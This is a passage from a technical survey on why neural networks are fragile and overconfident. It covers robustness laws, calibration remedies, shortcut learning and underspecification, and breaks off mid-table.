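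Fitting noisy labels does not always have this effect. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers trained on attacked examples can overfit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, with or without an attack, as long as the attacks are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider the two results compatible because the noise in Chen and colleagues' setting is low.

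### How large a stable network has to be

A model with more parameters has more exact fits to choose from, and some of them may be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculate how many parameters a smooth fit needs. Their law of robustness states that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of values in each input, p the number of parameters, and σ² the variance of the label noise. The quantity ε is how far the mean squared training error lies below σ². It equals σ² for an exact fit, so the first factor is then σ.

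The proof counts functions, much like the argument for uniform convergence. Suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1. When the input dimension d is large, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so the chance that one particular function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least √(nd/p).

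On CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million. For a network with 36.5 million parameters, the square root of nd/p is about 2. The network would need 153.6 million parameters, or 3,072 for every training image, to bring it down to 1.

The law depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in many dimensions. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube have it, and so do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
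- The labels are noisy, and the training error is below the noise level. Without noise, a small model might contain a smooth function that is simply correct.
- The weights are not enormous, and small changes to them change the output only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke prove that the law can fail for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

For the CIFAR-10 network, the resulting limit is too low to explain the observed fragility. The law measures distance on a scale where the cube of possible images has a diameter of 1, so an attack that shifts every pixel by 8/255 has length 0.031. If the labels are +1 and −1, this attack changes the output of a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 by at most about 0.06. To move the output from 1 to the boundary at 0, the constant would have to be at least 32. The comparison is rough, because the law doesn't specify its constants and real images don't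 fill the cube. Still, it suggests that the law allows networks much more stable than those that ordinary training produces.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They assume the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of 784, which puts the required size at 1 to 10 million parameters. This range is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but they call the comparison highly speculative.

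Their estimate for ImageNet is weaker. They suggest that good robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. But they also cite an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed.

The law changes considerably when the inputs have a different distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower limit on the slope of order √(n/p) for any distribution. The limit is only 0.04 for the CIFAR-10 network, which suggests that about one parameter per example might sometimes be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that the 2022 paper also found a limit of order n^(1/d) for inputs in a bounded region. The reason is that n points in such a region have neighbours about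 n^(−1/d) apart, and noisy labels at neighbouring points can differ by a fixed amount. The required slope grows in proportion to n when the input has one dimension, but with 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 examples raise it by less than 1%.

### Stable networks that training does not find

A large enough network can be stable, but the law doesn't guarantee that training will produce a stable one. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that for some datasets training produces an unstable network. They study two-layer ReLU networks that sort examples into two classes. Each example is a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, and the examples are nearly at right angles to one another.

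A robust network for such data is easy to write down, with one neuron per example that responds only near that example. If the examples are exactly at right angles to each other, changing the network's answer on any of them requires shifting that example by more than about √d/4.

Gradient descent tends to find a different solution. Vardi and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps, and build on earlier proofs about where it leads. Suppose we want to make the sum of squared weights as small as possible while every example's output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Once the network classifies every example correctly, further training moves the weights towards a point that meets the usual conditions for a minimum of this problem, though it need not be the lowest one.

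A network can keep its weights smaller by using neurons that many examples share. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 2,500 examples, each of length 100 and at right angles to the others. A linear classifier can use as its weight vector the sum of all the examples, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, divided by d. Two ReLU neurons can compute this classifier. The table compares it with the robust network, after each neuron is rescaled to minimise the sum of its squared weights without changing the output.

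| Network | Neurons | Sum of squared weights | Shift needed to change an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One neuron per example | 2,500 | about 5,000 | more than about 25 |

The shared network has a much smaller sum of squared weights but is easy to attack. A shift of length 2 can include a tiny amount of every training example, and all these contributions push the output the same way. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network that gradient flow can approach on such data has a similar weakness. The same shift, either added or subtracted, changes the network's answer on every training example, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/m) for m examples in reasonably balanced classes. The shift depends on the data and not on the particular network, which would explain why some attacks transfer between networks. Adding parameters by widening the network doesn't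 remove the weakness.

Their theorem covers only training examples, and it generally needs fewer of them than there are input dimensions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) remove both limits for data that form well-separated clusters, where all points in a cluster have the same label and there is no label noise. They prove that, given roughly as many examples as there are clusters, gradient flow reaches networks that classify new points accurately, even if the network has far more parameters than examples. But a shift much smaller than the distance between clusters changes these networks' answers on new points, even though a robust two-layer network exists. In this setting, gradient flow's preference for certain networks both prevents harmful overfitting and makes the networks fragile.

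This preference depends on the network's design. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite Min and Vidal's proof that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version leads gradient flow to robust networks on clustered data. They themselves show that training can be very slow even when it is converging to the most robust solution. They study a two-neuron network trained on two points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between the points.

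Gradient descent does move the boundary there, but the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a value fixed by the starting weights, which is almost never zero, and whose denominator grows like ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the distance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, it takes about 100 million steps to reach 0.05. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to be faster, but they prove the rate only for this tiny one.

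### How much fragility comes from fitting noise?

Peng and Yang conclude that no network that nearly interpolates its data can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. This is a serious limit when there are only a few input variables. But the extra error becomes large only when the attack size r is at least about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions, and they note that this threshold rises with d. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, the threshold is 0.996, on a scale where each input runs from 0 to 1. Even if images effectively had only 20 dimensions, it would be 0.58. An attack of 8/255 is about 0.03, so an attacker of that strength would hardly ever reach a noisy training image.

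Image labels also contain little noise, since most are correct. If 1% of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 were wrong at random, σ would be about 0.2, and Bubeck and Sellke's limit for an exact fit would fall from about 2 to 0.4. They suggest counting the difficult part of the task as noise too, but this interpretation is not part of the theorem.

Models that fit no noise can also be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier was easy to fool, although its 7,850 parameters are far too few to memorise 60,000 labels. Gilmer and colleagues' network for two spheres was also easy to fool, although its training data contained no wrong labels. These cases and Frei and colleagues' proof show that fitting noise exactly is one of several sources of fragility, and probably not the main one for image classifiers.

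How closely a model fits its training data can still matter a great deal for stability in regression with few inputs. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower, and attacked it by shifting each input by up to a tenth of its range. They recorded the errors on the remaining 92 cars after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted the training cars more closely, the median ordinary error rose from 0.595 to 0.681, and the error under attack rose from 1.313 to 3.042.

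Stopping training early would have avoided most of that increase. Bubeck and Sellke also recommend early stopping, because their law no longer applies if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. They cite a 2020 experiment that supports this remedy. In the car data, the error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary error at epoch 30. But at epoch 30 the error under attack was already more than twice the ordinary error. Even a perfect model would show some of this gap, because a car's fuel economy actually changes when its weight and horsepower shift by a tenth of their range.

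## Why are networks confident about inputs unlike anything they were trained on?

Networks can fail badly on inputs that look nothing like their training data, as well as on adversarial examples, which lie very close to ordinary images. Their confidence often gives little warning of these failures. When a straight line is fitted to data, the prediction interval widens as x moves away from the data. But far enough from its training data, a standard ReLU classifier almost always becomes more confident, with its confidence rising towards 100%. On realistic unfamiliar images, confidence usually falls, but often not by enough.

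### Certainty about meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a network would classify with high confidence. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and replaced the current best with the new version in any class where the new version scored higher. With a small network trained on MNIST digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, although the images looked nothing like digits.

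ImageNet networks were harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, the median confidence was 21.59%, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Images built from regular patterns fooled the networks more often, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images showed only part of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Training rewards a classifier for telling the classes apart, so it can rely on a detail that only one class has and ignore whether the rest of the object is there.

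Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. The retrained MNIST networks recognised the old fooling images, but the program could still evolve new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining. These images all come from a deliberate search for high confidence, so they don't show how networks respond to unfamiliar images that weren't optimised for it.

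### Overconfidence on ordinary test images

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that networks were overconfident even on ordinary test images. They sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight. A group with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80% has a gap of 10 percentage points.

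On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.53%. An older five-layer design was less accurate but had a calibration error of 4.85%. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues suggested a plausible cause, though they did not claim to have proved it. Once a network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the loss on the test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its labels.

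### Linear pieces that extend to infinity

Overconfidence far from the data has a different source. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each one. Multiplying any input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from zero in a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to one it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in a single region.

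From there on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one score's lead over the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence for that class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the same piece.

Suppose there is one input x and two classes with scores x and 0.2x + 1. The confidence in the first class is

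1 / (1 + e^(−(0.8x − 1)))

This is 0.45 at x = 1 and 0.999 at x = 10. At x = 100, it differs from 1 by less than 10^(−34). If all the training inputs lay between 0 and 3, nothing in the data would justify such certainty. The confidence depends on how far x is from the boundary between the classes, at x = 1.25, not on how far it is from the training data.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so real images can't be infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then made the images valid again by resetting every pixel value above 1 to 1. On each of four datasets, the network's confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7%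 of these images.

### Logistic regression does the same

The formula in the example is also a logistic regression, the classical method for predicting one of two classes, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −1. Its confidence tends to 1 in the same way. Part of the contrast with a straight-line fit therefore comes from the difference between classification and regression, not depth.

In linear regression, the best guess and the width of the interval are separate numbers, so the interval can widen whatever the guess is. In logistic regression, a single probability gives both the predicted class and the uncertainty about it. Statisticians can also put an interval around the slope, but predictions far from the data are still confident. Suppose the slope could be anything from 0.4 to 1.2, with the intercept fixed at −1. The probability then lies between 0.55 and 0.93 at x = 3, between 0.95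 and 1 at x = 10, and extremely close to 1 at x = 100. This range narrows as x moves away from the data, while the prediction interval of a straight line widens.

Someone who uses logistic regression with one or two inputs can at least see that x = 100 lies outside the data. It is much harder to tell whether an image with thousands of pixels lies outside the data.

### Drift towards a cautious prediction

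Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. They compared networks' outputs with the best constant prediction, which is the one with the lowest average training loss if the network ignores its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, so 10% for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They tested eight datasets, with shifts such as drawings instead of photographs and animal breeds missing from the training set. The easier it was to tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions generally came to the constant.

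Kang and colleagues propose that training leaves each layer most sensitive to the few directions that training images use. An unfamiliar image lies partly outside these directions, so the signal it produces shrinks from layer to layer. The biases, which do not depend on the input, then largely determine the output. They checked this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant prediction.

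This is compatible with the theorem because the two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every score by ten. Hein and colleagues' inputs are so large that they produce a strong signal. A drawing of a dog has pixel values of normal size in an unfamiliar arrangement, so its signal tends to be weak.

An input of normal size can still produce a strong signal if it contains a pattern that the network relies on, whether by accident or by design. Kang and colleagues found that digits deliberately altered with the fast gradient sign method produced larger signals than ordinary digits, and predictions farther from the constant. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, speckled noise also moved predictions away from the constant, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network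 had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

Even where the drift occurs, it can stop far too early. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of two ordinary networks, each with ten classes:

| Images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test images | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Another dataset (clothing for MNIST, house numbers for CIFAR-10) | 65.4% | 80.0% |
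| Smoothed random noise | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| The same noise, altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it can remain high. The CIFAR-10 network, trained only on animals and vehicles, has an average confidence of 80% on images of house numbers. A fully cautious network would assign 10% to each of its ten classes.

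### Newer vision models

In a large comparison of methods, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the images correctly, with a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly, with an error of 3.8%.

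Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on images with fog, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, calibration error rose in the older models and fell in the newer ones. The researchers explain that a shift in the data usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels some of the newer models' initial underconfidence.

This improvement is partly a coincidence. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence on ordinary images was about 77%. A shift that lowered its accuracy to 77% without changing its confidence would make the two averages match, even though its confidence would not have signaled the drop. The advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on images of skin lesions. Calibration error again rose with classification error for every design, so they attribute the earlier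 result to training on vast numbers of similar images.

Starting from a large pretrained model seems to help in other fields too. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Classifiers built on pretrained models were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

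Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can also state their confidence in an answer. The prompts in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), for example, ask for an answer followed by a percentage. Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover this percentage, because the model generates it as text, but it can also be misleading. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that stated confidence often does not match correctness, and that training on perturbed images improves the match. *VL-Calibration* (2026) manually reviewed 1,000 examples and traced most of the confident wrong answers to details that were not in the image or that the model had misperceived, and fewer to flawed reasoning.

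### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy is to divide every score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A user picks the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples set aside from training and testing. For Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, dividing by T cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

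Guo and colleagues assume that these examples come from the same source as the data the network sees in use. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels, makes a similar assumption in its standard form. When the data come from a different source, temperature scaling may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that, under heavy cloud, temperature scaling changed one model's calibration error from 40.0% to 40.3%.

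Calibrating a network on ordinary images can also make its confidence less accurate on corrupted ones. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, calibration raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two highest levels of corruption. EVA was underconfident on ordinary images, so calibration made it more confident, removing the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the corruption.

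Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the examples used to choose T. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks and matched a more complicated method designed for the purpose. But on several tasks it made calibration worse on ordinary test images. This kind of trade-off is hard to avoid because a single temperature raises or lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

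### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by several separately trained networks. The networks fit the same training labels but may predict different classes on other inputs, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. If three networks each assign a probability near 1 to one class on an input far from the data, the ensemble's confidence is about 1 when all three predict the same class, 2/3 when two agree, and 1/3 when all three differ. The ensemble may therefore still be confidently wrong on some inputs, because all its networks may make the same mistake.

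Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models under realistic shifts, whichever calibration method they used. On shifted data, applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better than applying it to the average. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the predictions slightly underconfident on familiar data, which helps after a shift. Adding texture images, which helped single models, often made ensembles worse.

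The best combination in their study was an ensemble of pretrained models, each with its own temperature. However, *Beyond Accuracy* found that ensembles removed only part of the calibration error under heavy cloud. Its ensemble members were separate classifiers on top of a pretrained model, which may have limited how much their predictions could differ.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian neural network replaces its single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions. Doing this for every layer takes a lot of computation. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that a bell-shaped distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

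To see why, suppose the slope of 0.8 in the two-class example is an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.4. Far from the data, each possible slope still gives a near-certain prediction, but negative slopes favour the other class.

| x | One slope | One slope, temperature 2 | Average over slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | practically 1 | practically 1 | 0.98 |

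Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence to 1, while the average over slopes levels off at 0.977, the probability that the slope is positive. That is still very confident so far from the data. If the slope's standard deviation were 0.8, the limit would be 0.84. "Fixes" therefore overstates the result, which depends heavily on how much uncertainty the method assigns to the weights. Ensembles may also work better under realistic shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembling improved robustness more than any single Bayesian method.

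### Distance-aware models

Unlike the prediction interval, none of these methods measures how far an input lies from the training data. An RBF network comes closer to doing so because it responds only near stored training points. When an input is far from all of them, every score is nearly zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove this and calculate the distance required. They call obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

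A common compromise keeps the deep network but replaces its last layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to known examples. In *Beyond Accuracy*, this roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud while accuracy stayed about the same. Another method, density-aware calibration, gives each image its own temperature based on how far its internal features in the network are from those of training examples. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened it in some tests on tissue slides, and had little effect on many other tasks. Both methods measure distance between these features, so they can fail if the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one.

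### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector is meant to reject unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the network's label. The simplest rejects every image for which the network's confidence is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 95% of its own test images. It also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise images.

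They improved this by also training on noise. For each noise image, they searched nearby for the version with the highest confidence and trained the network to give all classes equal probability there. The network then accepted only 12% of house numbers and no longer accepted noise images, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But it still accepted 71% of CIFAR-100 images, about as many as before. These look much like CIFAR-10 images but show different objects. The theorem also still applied, since multiplying noise by a median factor of 45, compared with 8 before, again produced 99.9% confidence.

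Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant to teach a network when not to answer. They trained it to predict the reward for each action, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. As the inputs became less like the training data, this network abstained more often and earned more reward than an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier could also abstain but almost never did, because abstaining was never the best action on its training examples. The method depends on the drift, so it offers little protection against adversarial images or other inputs that strengthen the signal inside the network.

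## Why can networks with the same test score behave differently in use?

A test score measures how often a network is right on data like its training data, but not which features of the input it relies on. Two networks with the same score may rely on different features, so a change of hospital or camera can affect them very differently. Yet many such changes lower the accuracy of almost every model by a predictable amount.

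### Cues that work only in the training data

Training favours any cue that predicts the label. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network can do well by classifying the ground. A test set from the same source has the same grass and sand, so the network can also score well there. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call reliance on such cues shortcut learning and argue that it underlies many of deep learning's problems.

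In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, but in 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

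A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, scores 0.861 on the combined set, so the 0.931 partly reflects an ability to tell the hospitals apart. Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

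To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
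| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the internal test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. In Indiana, the original network scored 0.815, while networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays scored 0.725 and 0.756, so the shortcut seems mainly to have inflated the original network's internal score.

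### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify objects by shape or by texture. They used software to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of an object in one picture with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks classified each image into one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

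The training data largely determined this preference. When the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, and it was more robust than the ordinary network to almost every kind of image distortion they tried.

However, a forced choice between two cues shows only which cue a network follows when the two conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured the effect. They found that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small contours rather than the outline of the whole object. This fits the earlier finding that a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses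 70% of the time, since such patches contain small contours as well as texture. Burgert and colleagues also found that medical models depend more on colour and satellite models more on texture, so a shortcut known from photographs may not matter in another field.

### Why networks use shortcuts they don't need

Networks can learn a shortcut, such as an image's background, even when the proper cue would be enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two reasons for this in linear classifiers trained on easy tasks. Gradient descent tends to find small weights, and using the background for most examples while memorising the few exceptions can take smaller weights than using the proper cue alone. Gradient descent also gives the background some weight early in training and can be very slow to remove it.

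Results from networks fit this account. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that when the shortcut was simple, such as background brightness, networks relied on it almost exclusively. They often still classified every exception in the training set correctly, but their accuracy on new exceptions dropped steeply.

A network's answers are also less stable on the exceptions it has memorised. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, altered every training image in the same way and found that the network's answer changed far more often on exceptions. Kumar used this difference to find exceptions in Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Giving the detected images more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% reached with groups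 labelled by hand.

### Retraining with another random seed

Training can return many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such training underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can then determine which model the user gets. By contrast, if a shortcut is the best way to predict the training labels, every retrained network should have the same weakness.

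The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also took a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images and trained 30 separate copies of it further on ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and the other stress tests use heavily corrupted ImageNet images.

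| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ImageNet, and a copy's ImageNet score barely predicts how well it will do on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet, the copies have nearly equal accuracy, but two of them disagree on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

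The random seed still accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy, since every copy of ResNet-50 loses more than 50 points on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit equally well, so the true range of accuracy may be wider.

A medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina showed similar variation. Ten versions of the system differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but clearly differently on the new one.

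### Two inputs that are always equal

Linear regression can be underspecified too. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the target is their common value. The model b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ fits perfectly whenever b₁ + b₂ = 1. At the new input (1, −1), it predicts b₁ − b₂, which can be any number.

| b₁ | b₂ | Prediction at (2, 2) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
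| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | −99 | 2 | 199 |

With gradient descent, the final coefficients depend on the starting values. Because the two inputs are equal in every training example, each step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so b₁ − b₂ stays constant. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 0 at the new input (1, −1), while training from (3, −1) ends at (2.5, −1.5), which predicts 4. Both results give the same prediction whenever the inputs are equal, so test examples of that kind can't distinguish them.

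Regression software would reveal the problem immediately, because the least-squares formula has no unique solution when the two inputs are equal, and the program drops one or prints a warning. If the inputs are only almost equal, the prediction interval is wide where the model is unreliable. For example, with 100 examples, noise of standard deviation 1, and inputs that each have a standard deviation of about 1 but typically differ by 0.01, the 95% interval is about ±2 at (1, 1) and about ±40 at (1, −1).

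The same warning would be useless for an overparameterised network, because many settings of its weights always fit the training data equally well, and most of the differences between those settings may be harmless. The user needs to know whether two *cues*, such as lung tissue and a hospital's scanner, always occur together in the training data. But the data contain only pixels, with no column for either cue.

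Linear models with similar test scores can also behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection of variants to represent these groups. The models were about equally accurate on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy on the British data was only weakly related to its accuracy on the other people (a rank correlation of 0.135).

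In the epidemic example, early case numbers determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is the same for β = 0.3 and D = 10 as for β = 0.7 and D = 2, but the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

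### When accuracy falls by a regular amount

Not every shift exposes such differences. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original steps as closely as they could. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet and from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their new accuracy was close to

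1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues conclude that the models lost accuracy because the new test images were a little harder than the old ones. They could almost restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest new images. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones.

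In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. They converted each accuracy to standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, and plotted the values after the shift against those before it. The table shows how much of the variation a straight line explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² |
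|---|---|
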